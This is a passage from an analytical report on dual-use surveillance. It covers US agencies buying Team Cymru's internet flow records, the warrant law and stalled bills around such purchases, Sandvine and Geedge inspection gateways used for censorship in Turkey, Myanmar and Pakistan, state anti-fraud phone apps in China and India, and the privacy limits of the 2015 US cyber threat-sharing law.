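In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, was investigating Candiru, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Using three months of Team Cymru's traffic data, the researchers identified a computer that they believed Candiru's spyware had infected and contacted its owner. This was a good use of the data, but it also showed that a skilled user can identify a particular person from flow records.

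### Who bought access, and why

Motherboard reported in 2022, based on procurement records, that the Navy, the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for Augury. The sales went through Argonne Ridge Group, an affiliate of Team Cymru. Later records and press inquiries revealed more buyers and some of their reasons for buying it.

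| Buyer | Stated use |
|---|---|
| Army, Cyber Command | None given |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) | "Various counterintelligence purposes" |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Tracking foreign intelligence hackers; also insider threats and money laundering |
| FBI | A trial that would add bought flow records to those its cyber analysts already had |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Finding weaknesses in US and allied systems |
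| Secret Service | None given; it had contracts with Argonne Ridge Group |
| Internal Revenue Service | None given; 404 Media first reported its interest and later listed it as a buyer |

The fullest explanation for buying these records comes from the counterintelligence agency, which protects companies that do classified work. *U.S. Counterintel Buys Access to the Backbone of the Internet*, by the technology news site 404 Media, drew on internal documents obtained through a public records request. The agency's analysts had to check suspicious addresses with the NSA and other offices, and sometimes waited days for an answer that a commercial tool would provide at once. Staff also considered placing their own collectors around the world but concluded that this would cost substantially more.

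Those are sound reasons for a defender to buy the tool. But an analyst who asks the NSA about an address has to tell someone outside the agency, and buying the tool removes that incidental check. The documents also list people the agency wanted to target, including money launderers and insider threats. An insider threat is usually an employee, so targeting one can mean investigating an individual American. 404 Media noted that Team Cymru's data may be of little use for some of these tasks.

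### How much the records cover

A government procurement record lists more than 550 collection points worldwide and at least 100 billion new records a day. Marketing claims are larger. One website advertised that Augury gave visibility into 93% of internet traffic, and Team Cymru's own site promised a "super majority" of all online activity. 404 Media's *U.S. Nuke Agency Buys Internet Backbone Data* reports the claimed coverage as more than 90%.

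In a post on its website responding to the reporting, Team Cymru denied being a data broker and said that it tracks compromised and hostile machines, holds no subscriber data, and gives nobody raw or bulk flow records. It also said that sampling leaves only about one in every 10,000 flows. This is compatible with the marketing, because collection points could be on routes that carry 93% of traffic and still log a tiny fraction of it.

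Sampling hides a single small visit much better than a large transfer or a daily habit. Routers commonly sample individual packets, the small pieces into which a network divides data. If Team Cymru's sources do the same, the student's 210 kB visit, about 150 packets, has a 1.5% chance of leaving any record. Tracing it through a VPN requires records of both connections, and there is about a one in 4,000 chance of having both. A hacker who steals a gigabyte sends around 700,000 packets and would leave about 70 records. Someone who loads the same page every day for a year would leave about five.

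Team Cymru also points out that about 44% of the million most popular websites sit behind shared delivery networks, where many sites use the same address, so a flow record cannot show which of those sites a person visited. Many of the other 56% also share servers, but some have their own address. The company's conclusion that flow records cannot be used to identify an individual is too strong, given how Citizen Lab used them.

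The dispute over what the data contains is harder to settle. A Navy procurement record lists web addresses visited, cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a browser) and full packet captures of email, remote desktop and file-sharing traffic. Screenshots that Motherboard obtained also appeared to show cookies, web addresses and email data. Team Cymru replied that it obtains no packet captures from third parties and generates all of them on its own infrastructure, including decoy machines that attract attackers. It said the cookies and web addresses relate to malicious servers.

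That explanation fits the Navy's list, which does not state where the packets came from. The company also argues, less convincingly, that collecting email is impossible because most email is encrypted "end-to-end". The Google figures it cites measure encryption in transit, and they show that 25% of outgoing mail lacked even that protection in 2022. Encryption would have made bulk collection of email much less useful, but not impossible.

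### The NSA's purchases

The Pentagon told Wyden in March 2021 which of its agencies were buying Americans' data, but refused to let him publish the answer. It allowed publication only after he blocked the nomination of a new NSA director. In a letter dated December 11, 2023, released by Wyden (2024), General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, confirmed that the agency buys and uses flow records "related to wholly domestic internet communications", as well as records of traffic between the United States and other countries. He did not name the sellers.

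Nakasone wrote that the NSA acquires commercial data for foreign intelligence, cybersecurity and "other authorized mission purposes". His only example was protecting the companies that supply the American military. He also wrote that the agency does not buy location data from phones or cars known to be in the United States.

He said the NSA checks that each purchase is lawful, uses technical filters to reduce the amount of information about Americans, and regularly reviews whether each dataset is still useful. In a second letter, Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, added that when a purchase would bring in a large amount of sensitive data on Americans, the head of the agency concerned, or a delegate, must approve it and tighten the rules on searching and keeping the data. All of these checks are internal. Wyden had also asked whether an inspector general had reviewed the purchases,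 and was told in 2021 and again in 2023 that none had.

An NSA official later described a narrower practice to Nextgov (*NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says*, 2024). The official said that data involving an American address covers only traffic with a foreign address or traffic in which at least one party is a foreign intelligence target, such as a hacker. This can be consistent with Nakasone's letter, because a foreign hacker who rents a server in Texas to attack a company in Virginia creates wholly domestic traffic, and defenders have good reason to look for it. To apply that limit, though, the NSA must either give its targets to the seller or filter the records after they arrive, and the official did not say which. If the NSA filters them itself, it would receive many other people's records before discarding them.

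### Investigations of individuals

The most direct allegation of misuse concerns NCIS, which investigates both crimes and spying in the Navy. In 2022 a whistleblower told Wyden's office that NCIS was buying and using Team Cymru's data without warrants, and that the data included some communications content. The whistleblower had already complained to superiors and to the Pentagon's inspector general. The Navy replied that NCIS had used flow records only for counterintelligence, not in criminal investigations, and needed no warrant for them. The inspector general said its office was reviewing a letter from Wyden on the subject.

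Both accounts could be accurate, because counterintelligence often means investigating a particular person without bringing a criminal case. Counterintelligence has also targeted many people who were not spies. According to Just Security, an Army intelligence program during the Vietnam War kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists.

None of the published documents describes an agency using purchased flow records to investigate an ordinary person. That absence is weak evidence of restraint, since the agencies are secretive about their sources and no inspector general had examined the purchases when the Pentagon answered Wyden. The documents do show that the records came to serve more purposes. Providers handed them over to fight malware, and agencies then bought access for counterintelligence and for hunting insider threats and money launderers.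 In Koops's terms, this spread was hard to contest because the internet users concerned did not know that providers had handed over the records.

### Why a purchase needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. For decades the courts held that people lose that protection for information they give to a third party, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone companies' location records. It reasoned that people cannot live normally without a phone and that the records reveal almost everywhere they go.

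On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google search its location records for phones within 150 meters of the building, and they eventually received three names. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though they had obtained only a short stretch of each person's movements. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google had moved these records onto users' devices in 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants.

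In both cases the police had compelled a company to hand over data. Moultrie wrote in 2023 that he knew of no law or ruling, including *Carpenter*, that requires a court order for data that foreign adversaries, companies and private individuals can buy just as easily. The argument has some force, because a ban on purchases would keep American agencies from seeing records that a foreign government could still buy. Opponents reply that the harm to privacy is the same whether the government demands the records or pays for them. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts have not yet decided the question for location data. Such purchases are also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms.

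Even if a court required a warrant to buy location data, it would still have to decide whether flow records, which list the addresses someone contacted, are more like location records or dialled numbers. *Carpenter* distinguished the two, which favors the government. The crisis hotline and the clinic in the university log support requiring a warrant, since a few addresses can reveal as much as a trip across town.

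Statutes leave a similar gap. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, explains that a 1986 privacy law stops some communications companies from selling customer data to the government but does not cover data brokers, which barely existed then. A company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to an agency. Team Cymru says it is not a data broker, but it occupies the same position between providers and agencies.

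Wyden has tried to use consumer law instead. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against X-Mode Social, a broker whose phone location data had reached military contractors. The commission held that people must agree specifically to the sale of such data to government contractors for national security purposes. Wyden asked the director of national intelligence to apply the same standard to all the data that intelligence agencies buy and to delete any that did not meet it. The commission's order covers only location data.

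### The 2024 framework and the stalled bills

An official review completed in 2022 found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were buying or what they were doing with it, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023). The intelligence director's office responded with common rules in May 2024 and soon replaced them with a binding version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). It sets general principles for all purchased data and stricter requirements for data it classes as sensitive. One principle forbids agencies to act against a person "based solely on" the exercise of constitutional rights, as Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* reports. Because of the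 word "solely", an agency could still act if it cited any second reason.

Each agency decides which of its data is sensitive. Under the framework, data qualifies if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal volume of activity that reveals a "pattern of life". Just Security criticises both tests as vague and notes that the framework does not even name location data as sensitive. Team Cymru maintains that its product contains no subscriber information and shows no pattern of life, and an agency that accepted this description would not need to apply the stricter rules to flow records.

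The framework has at least produced some disclosure. In September 2026 the intelligence director's office published its first public report on the purchases, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, noted that federal law enforcement had not been similarly open and urged Congress to require it.

In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. Members then put similar bans into bills to renew Section 702. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced on March 12, 2026, would forbid the federal government to buy Americans' data from brokers, according to Rep. Lofgren's office. A rival bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee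 also addresses broker sales. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing floor votes on such reforms before the law lapsed in June. Whether a ban would stop sales of flow records may depend on how it defines a data broker.

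## Network security products and phone security apps used to watch whole populations

Purchased flow records give an agency a small sample of traffic, without content, and the agency still has to find out who was using each IP address. A government that can give orders to its country's internet providers can collect much more by putting inspection equipment in their data centres and logging a phone number beside every connection. Vendors sell this equipment as network security, and it can stop malware, but governments have also used it to block news sites and VPNs and to send spyware to people trying to download ordinary software.

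### One mechanism, different rules

A security gateway sits between a group of users and the internet and applies deep packet inspection to their traffic. It sorts packets into sessions, each an exchange between one device and one server. It then identifies the program that produced each session and extracts details such as the site's name, which most encrypted connections still send unencrypted. Finally, it checks these details against a list of rules. Each rule specifies an action, such as allowing, slowing, blocking, redirecting or logging the session.

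The procedure is the same whatever the reason for listing an entry. A company's security team and a censor can both use every feature of the gateway without changing the equipment.

| What the gateway can do | Defender's use | Censor's or spy's use |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name of the requested site | Block a site that spreads malware | Block a newspaper |
| Recognise the program behind an encrypted connection | Spot known malware | Spot a VPN |
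| Redirect a download | Send the user to a warning page | Send the user to spyware |
| Match a session to a subscriber | Warn the owner of an infected phone | Find out who opened a banned site |

A gateway can recognise a program without decrypting its traffic by calculating a fingerprint from how the program opens an encrypted connection, such as which encryption methods it offers and in what order. Defenders use a common fingerprint called JA3 to identify malware. Lantern (2026), which makes software for getting around censorship, found JA3 among the 224 fields in session logs leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. The logs also mark connections that hide the site's name. On an office network that might point to malware, but on a national network it also picks out people trying to avoid censorship.

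Reading the contents of encrypted traffic is harder. The gateway has to end the user's encrypted connection, read the traffic and open a second connection to the real site. The user's browser then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the site's and shows a warning, unless the device is set to trust it. An employer can change that setting on laptops it owns, but a government cannot easily do so on millions of private phones, and some apps refuse any certificate but their own. Most national systems therefore reveal more about which sites people visit than about what they read there.

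### Sandvine's traffic managers

Sandvine, a company from Waterloo, Ontario, makes equipment that internet providers use to manage traffic, for example by slowing large downloads in the evening so that video calls keep working. According to SecurityWeek, Sandvine's PacketLogic devices can also block traffic, log it and insert material into it.

Citizen Lab's *BAD TRAFFIC* (2018) reported that internet scans had found inspection devices on Türk Telekom's network. When hundreds of people in Turkey and Syria tried to download certain legitimate Windows programs, the devices redirected them to altered versions containing government spyware. The spyware was at first FinFisher, a commercial product marketed for lawful interception, and later StrongPity. SC Media reported that the Turkish government also used the devices to block Wikipedia and the websites of a Dutch broadcaster and the Kurdistan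 Workers' Party.

In Egypt, Citizen Lab found similar devices redirecting customers of dozens of internet providers to advertisements and cryptocurrency-mining scripts. Whoever ran the scheme apparently did it for money, a purpose even further from managing traffic than censorship.

The Register's *Citizen Lab says Sandvine network gear aids government spyware* (2018) reported that Sandvine called the findings inaccurate and misleading. The researchers had identified the devices by matching their characteristics to PacketLogic. This match is good evidence of who made the devices, but it does not show who wrote the rules.

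If Türk Telekom bought the equipment to manage traffic, as other providers do, the Turkish case fits Koops's definition of function creep well. The devices took on censorship and then spyware delivery through rule changes that no user could see. In Pakistan, the telecommunications authority issued a tender in 2018 for a Web Monitoring System that would search the web for keywords and block content the authority considered immoral, according to IETF's *Shadows of control*, slides on an Amnesty International investigation. The keyword search did not work well, but the blocking did. The first version ran on technology from Sandvine, whose equipment was also used in Turkey, but Pakistan's was an ordinary censorship purchase rather than function creep because censorship was the stated purpose from the start.

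### Geedge Networks, built for state control

Geedge had ties to state censorship from the start. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, which filters China's internet. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces many of the company's staff to MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that helped develop the firewall. MESA's own history lists a "cybersecurity assurance task" for the Communist Party's 2012 congress among its achievements, so the term "cybersecurity" already covered protecting a political event six years before Geedge was founded.

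Information about Geedge's business comes from a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that a coalition of news organisations and rights groups, including Amnesty International and the Tor Project, studied the documents for almost a year before publishing in September 2025. The documents show sales to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the files, found a fifth foreign client but could not identify it. Geedge claims more than 40 "global service providers" on its website but does not name any country. The company did not answer detailed questions from The Globe and Mail.

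Ablove, Walker and colleagues used the leaked source code to build a working copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, and presented the results at a security conference in August 2026. They found that the copy's behavior matched that of one of the three known devices that the Great Firewall uses to send false answers to domain lookups, according to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. They also found that the code was fragile and full of bugs, which people trying to get around the censorship may be able to exploit.

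### What the system records in Myanmar

The best documented customer is the military government of Myanmar, which seized power in February 2021. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, traces the installation from a pilot in 2022 to 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecommunications companies. A tap on the optical fibre copies passing traffic to the gateway, which analyses and logs it. Command centres in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw, collect the records and set blocking rules for the whole country.

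The files include a list of 55 apps to block first, among them Signal and popular VPNs, and Geedge's technicians trained staff at Myanmar's National Cyber Security Center to block VPNs and limit YouTube. On paper, though, the product looks like cyber defense. The junta's draft contract calls it a "secure web gateway", and the center that operates it also contains the country's computer emergency response team.

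Lantern examined the format of the log at a site in Yangon that serves Mytel, a mobile operator partly owned by the military. For each session the log has columns for the following:

- the customer's account and phone number;
- the identifying numbers of the handset and the SIM card;
- the user's location;
- the server the user contacted;
- the result of any attempt to decrypt the connection.

These columns show what the system can record, but not how often it decrypted anything. Identifying a user takes no decryption. In the university log, an investigator had to look up the owner of laptop-207 in separate login records, but at the Mytel site, the phone number is in the same row as the server's address.

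Justice For Myanmar adds that the system can track a mobile subscriber's location in real time by linking their activity to the nearest cell tower. Since January 2025, a cybersecurity law has required internet providers to store user data for up to three years. Officials could use these records to see which banned news sites people had visited long before they came under suspicion.

The evidence that the equipment led to particular arrests is weaker. Justice For Myanmar cites a count of nearly 1,500 arrests between 2022 and 2024 over posts on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, but informers and officials can read public posts without a gateway. The group also describes the execution of two democracy activists, known as Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, and links their arrests to location and usage records from the Norwegian operator Telenor. But both men were arrested in late 2021, before Geedge's pilot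 began.

### Relationship maps in Xinjiang

Geedge sells an analysis program called Cyber Narrator alongside the gateway. In the Myanmar paperwork, the program is for finding the addresses of "evasive" proxies, servers that help people get around blocking. Geedge and MESA have been testing much broader functions since 2022 in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has kept Uyghurs and other Muslims under intense surveillance. According to Global Voices, the program can graph a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and websites. Other functions raise an alert when a listed person enters a certain area, changes SIM card or calls abroad, and search a monitored group's locations for unusual gatherings.

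Lantern found separate versions of Cyber Narrator for Xinjiang and Myanmar in the same code repository, along with a diagram of a Yangon data centre showing the program's servers in the racks. The two customers share the software, but this does not prove that the junta received every function tested in Xinjiang. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* similarly describes the export business as China's domestic system broken into components for sale.

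InterSecLab's list of the Geedge system's capabilities, as quoted by OSnews, also includes giving individual users reputation scores based on their online activity and infecting users with malware by altering their traffic. Citizen Lab found a similar method of infection in Turkey, but there it was a new use for equipment that mostly manages traffic, while Geedge's system had the ability built in.

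One part of the Geedge case does resemble function creep. The company's staff manage foreign systems remotely from China, and Global Voices reports that they shared data on clients' internet users with students at MESA. A government that buys a censorship system may intend to watch its own population, but it has not necessarily agreed to supply research data to a foreign laboratory, and the internet users agreed to neither the surveillance nor the sharing.

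### What trade restrictions achieved

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department added Sandvine to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods and technology. The department's stated reason was that the Egyptian government used Sandvine's equipment to monitor the web on a mass scale and block news (Federal Register, 2024). The department would probably have refused any licence, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*.

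Investors soon pushed through a change of ownership and a new board at Sandvine, according to Access Now's *Proceed with caution*. By October 2024, Sandvine had left 32 countries that the Commerce Department considered undemocratic and was leaving 24 more. The department took it off the Entity List that month and gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). Access Now, a digital rights group that had supplied evidence against Sandvine for years, worried that eight months was too short to prove a lasting change.

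Of the remedies tried on these products, this one had the largest visible effect on a vendor. However, the figures count the places where Sandvine does business, not the devices still running in places it has left.

Sandvine pulled out of Pakistan in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge supplied a second version of the country's Web Monitoring System the same year, according to Amnesty International (2025). Global Voices attributes Sandvine's departure to pressure from American sanctions, although the United States did not sanction the company until 2024. It also reports that Geedge built on the hardware Sandvine had left and improved the system's ability to track traffic and block VPNs. The Globe and Mail describes Geedge as stepping into a vacuum. In 2024 Pakistan's telecommunications authority acknowledged blocking content more than 100,000 times.

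Amnesty also investigated a separate Pakistani system for intercepting the communications of particular people. By entering a phone number, the authorities can obtain the owner's calls, texts and location, and see which websites the owner visits. If a site is unencrypted, they can also read its pages. Amnesty estimates that the system can cover more than four million people at once. Pakistani law requires warrants, but Amnesty found that the authorities often ignored this. The German company Utimaco supplied the main technology through Datafusion, an Emirati company.

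Export controls might have applied to some of these sales. Amnesty wrote to Germany's export control office and its Canadian counterpart, and both acknowledged the letters but did not answer its questions. The German government also refused to tell parliament whether it had licensed the exports. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved the sales, missed them or had no power over them.

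A listing like Sandvine's would probably hurt Geedge less. Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, owned Sandvine in 2018, and losing access to American technology threatened Sandvine's whole business. Geedge assembles its hardware in China, and Fang has said he founded the company in response to the Chinese government's policy of encouraging firms to expand abroad. Justice For Myanmar still wants international sanctions on Geedge.

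Geedge uses some Western components. Niagara Networks, an American company, supplied hardware or software for the new Pakistani system. Geedge also used a licensing program from a subsidiary of the French company Thales to limit how long its clients could run its software. Thales replied that the program has nothing to do with surveillance and that Geedge's products work without it. If Thales is right, Geedge would lose a convenient way to collect payment if the program were cut off, but the gateways would keep running.

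### When an operator withdraws

Telecommunications companies have more control than these suppliers, because Geedge's equipment must be installed in their data centres. Several telecommunications companies in Myanmar had foreign owners when the military seized power, and some of those owners left. Telenor announced the sale of its Myanmar business in June 2021. The buyer, Investcom, became a joint venture between a Lebanese group and a Myanmar conglomerate with military links. The business, now called ATOM, is one of the 13 companies on Justice For Myanmar's list. Before leaving, Telenor had handed over the traffic data or blocked the phones of 1,300 customers.

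Telenor's departure ended its involvement but left its former customers with an operator less likely to refuse the junta. Staying would not have protected them either, because the company was already obeying the military's orders. In April 2025 the Japanese firms Sumitomo and KDDI said their joint venture would reduce its support for the state operator MPT, the first to install Geedge's system, but the venture remains an investor.

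British, Norwegian and Danish development funds are investors in Frontiir, another provider on the list. Frontiir denies having Geedge's hardware, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab conclude from the leaked diagrams that the denial is false. The British and Danish funds said they were discussing customers' data with the company. Unlike a former owner, they can still demand an inspection of the data centre as shareholders.

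### China's anti-fraud app

Encryption limits what gateways can read, but an app on the phone can reach calls and messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. How much it reaches depends on the permissions the phone grants. Users can normally refuse a permission or delete the app, but manufacturers can install apps in a protected part of the phone's storage, where users cannot easily remove them. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) cites research on phones from four large makers that found such apps sending user data to remote servers, with no clean way to opt out.

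China's Ministry of Public Security launched an anti-fraud app in 2021. Its official purpose is to warn people about scams and let them report suspicious calls and messages to the police. Phone and online fraud is a serious problem in China, and the app's database of 3.8 million fraudulent websites is a plausible way to fight it. The app also collects users' real names, identity numbers and phone numbers when they register, and it can read the live call log and details of the phone's connection to nearby cell towers. The app was officially voluntary, but some local governments pressed residents and students to install it, and it became one of the country's ten most downloaded apps.

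Zhang and Sastry describe surveillance through the app as a possibility, and its critics mostly discuss what the police could do with the data. In at least one reported case, its use went further. In September 2021 the Financial Times reported that police had contacted a user in Shanghai and asked about contacts abroad, a day after the person opened an American financial news site. Fake investment sites are a common kind of fraud, so flagging a visit to an unfamiliar financial site could fall within the app's purpose. Asking about foreign contacts looks more like political policing. One account doesn't show how common such calls were.

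Officials have pursued fraud at the network level too. Global Voices reports that Geedge's project in Jiangsu province was related to a scam-detection system, so a company built around censorship was also doing work most people would welcome. Residents could not easily tell if such a system was being used for something else.

### India's order and its withdrawal

On November 28, 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications gave phone makers 90 days to begin installing its Sanchar Saathi app on every new handset sold in the country. It also told them to try to add the app through software updates to phones already made but not yet sold. The order said nobody should disable or restrict the app's functions. The department sent the order to the companies privately, and the public learned of it from press reports on December 1.

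Sanchar Saathi had been a voluntary app since January of that year. It lets people check whether a second-hand handset is genuine, see which phone connections are registered in their name, report suspected fraud, and report a stolen phone so that the networks can block it. The department justified the order as a telecom cybersecurity measure, because criminals copy the identifying numbers of legitimate handsets.

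On Android phones, the app asks for permission to make and manage calls, send texts, read call and text logs, open photos and files, and use the camera. Each permission has an innocent explanation. For example, the camera reads the barcode on a phone's box, and the logs let a user report a fraudulent call without typing in the number. On iPhones, it asks for much less access.

Opposition politicians called it a snooping app. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that a later update could turn it into a tool for finding banned apps or flagging VPN use. Critics did not point to any case in which the government had used the app to spy on someone. They objected that a compulsory app with broad permissions and state-controlled updates would be easy to repurpose, and that the change would be hard to notice.

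On December 2 the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said that users were free to delete the app, which seemed to conflict with the text of the order. Reports the same day suggested that Apple did not intend to comply. On December 3 the government dropped the requirement, saying that 14 million people had already downloaded the app and that its growing popularity had made the requirement unnecessary.

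The timing suggests that the protests and the prospect of a dispute with Apple mattered more. Phone makers had leverage because the order could work only if they carried it out. It also helped that no phones yet carried the app under the order, so the government lost little by withdrawing it. In Myanmar, by contrast, the mobile operators faced a military government that had already taken power by force, and they installed the equipment.

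No court ruled on the Indian order, so its reversal did not set a legal limit on compulsory security apps. South Korea had gone further in 2015, when it required telecommunications companies to equip every phone sold to someone under 19 with an app that blocks harmful content.

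## The US cyber threat sharing law and its limits on use

The US Congress wrote limits on use into a cyber defense program before it began. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act became law on December 18, 2015, as part of a large spending bill. It encourages companies to tell each other and the federal government about attacks on their networks, and it lists what the government may do with the information, including several uses unrelated to computers.

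### How the sharing works

The Act covers cyber threat indicators, which describe an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks an attack. An indicator might be the address of a server that controls malware, a trick for getting past a login page, or a cyber signature of the kind the NSA searched for under Section 702. The definition ends with a catch-all for "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". Congress narrowed the catch-all by defining a threat to exclude actions that the First Amendment protects. An official therefore cannot lawfully stretch the term "cyber threat", in the way Fidler describes, to cover a protest or a news article.

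Sharing is voluntary. Many companies had been reluctant to share because customers might sue them, or because exchanging information with competitors can violate antitrust law. The Act allows them to share indicators despite other laws that would forbid it. It also protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

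In return, a company must check each indicator, or have software check it, and remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The duty covers only information the company knows is personal when it shares the indicator.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) receives the indicators through Automated Indicator Sharing, a system it opened in 2016. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* requires DHS to pass them on "in an automated manner with all of the appropriate Federal entities". These are the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, DHS itself, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so both can receive the data. Software checks the indicators for personal information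 and sends any fields that may contain it to a human reviewer. DHS withholds those fields during the review and shares the rest immediately.

### A phishing email as an indicator

DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* explains the removal duty using the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or file. The table applies that guidance to an invented email sent to a hospital's accounts clerk.

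| Part of the email | Content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | billing@lakeside-supply.example | May stay |
| Recipient | maria.ortiz@hospital.example | Must go |
| Subject | Overdue invoice 4471 | May stay |
| Technical headers | Message number and mailing program | May stay |
| Greeting | Dear Maria, I hope your knee has healed | Name and injury must go |
| Link | pay-4471.example/login | May stay |
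| Attachment | invoice.zip, which contains malware | May stay |

The greeting is the hardest part to judge. The guidance generally treats the content of a phishing email as related to the threat, and the mention of the knee shows that the attacker had researched the clerk. But the hospital can leave out the name and the injury and still report that the message referred to the recipient's health.

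The sender's address may belong to an innocent supplier whose account the attacker took over. The address can still be shared, because other organisations need it to recognise the email. The duty therefore protects Maria better than it protects the supplier, who is also a victim of the attack.

Once the hospital submits the indicator, DHS removes the hospital's name and distributes the rest. A security team at the Treasury could then search its old logs for anyone who opened the link, and warn them.

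### What the government may do with the data

The Act allows federal agencies to use the data "solely for" five purposes:

- "A cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a computer system, or the information on it, from a threat or a weakness.
- Identifying a threat, "including the source", or a weakness. The source can be a person, so this purpose covers finding out who sent the email.
- Responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or "serious economic harm, including a terrorist act". The threat does not have to involve a computer.
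- Dealing with a serious threat to a child, including sexual exploitation. Agencies may investigate and prosecute such cases as well as prevent harm.
- Preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the threats of death, injury or economic harm, along with certain listed offences. These are fraud and identity theft, espionage and censorship, and theft of trade secrets.

The last item extends beyond cyber defense. Its fraud provisions include the main federal law against hacking, which serves cyber defense, but the espionage chapter also covers leaks of defense secrets. If an indicator helped identify someone who had given classified files to a reporter, the Act would allow prosecutors to use that indicator.

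Another clause (published on govinfo) bars governments at every level from using the data to regulate a company's lawful activities. A health regulator could not base a fine on the hospital's report. However, regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the data in writing rules. The surveillance blog emptywheel criticised this exception as wider than the one in the Senate's version.

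Congress wrote these non-cyber uses into the law, so they are not function creep in Koops's sense. But it gave the final wording little scrutiny. *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) counted five bills on the subject. Negotiators put a merged text into the spending bill, so neither chamber voted on it separately. The Senate's bill had required a threat of death or harm to be imminent, while the final law requires it to be specific. emptywheel considered this a slight improvement, although a specific threat can still be years away.

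### The dispute in 2015

Senator Wyden called the legislation "a surveillance bill by another name". He and other critics objected to the broad definition of an indicator, the weak duty to remove personal information and the automatic sharing of data with the NSA. They also feared that the police would use the data to investigate ordinary crimes without a warrant.

Supporters replied that the bill's limits dealt with these problems. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2015), the country's largest business lobby, called the privacy protections "robust". It pointed out that the bill's sponsors had narrowed sharing to cybersecurity purposes and had removed a power to use indicators to prosecute serious violent felonies. Those were real concessions, and the second removed a use that had little to do with network defense.

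The Senate rejected Wyden's amendment, which would have required companies to remove personal information unless it was necessary to identify a threat. It also rejected an amendment from Senator Tom Cotton, which the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015) listed as pending when debate resumed on October 27. Cotton's amendment would have protected companies that gave indicators directly to the FBI or the Secret Service, bypassing the DHS system and its privacy check.

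### What the reviews found

The Act requires the seven agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to report jointly every two years. They have published five reports, covering 2016 to 2024. The DHS inspector general also reviews the sharing system, and DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the fullest figures on the system's use.

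| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

The total of almost 45 million overstates how much companies shared. DHS adds up separate collections for federal agencies and for the public, so it can count one indicator twice. A few participants also account for most of the volume. The fall in 2022 came after a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part. The rise in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. In June 2019, only six participants outside the federal government were sharing anything, according to the Intelligence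 Community Inspector General (2019), who compiles the joint reports.

These figures do not show the large influx of customer data that critics feared. None of the five joint reports found that an agency had received personal information unrelated to a threat. No agency had received a notice that someone had failed to remove such information. DHS privacy officials did find personal information in the shared indicators, but judged all of it directly related to a threat, which the Act allows.

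The data's poor quality may have protected people too. The Treasury's security center stopped taking the feed in early 2020 because it was not useful, and other agencies complained that indicators came with no explanation of why they were suspicious. A list of malicious servers is much less revealing than a year of flow records, so an agency interested in ordinary people would have had little reason to misuse the feed.

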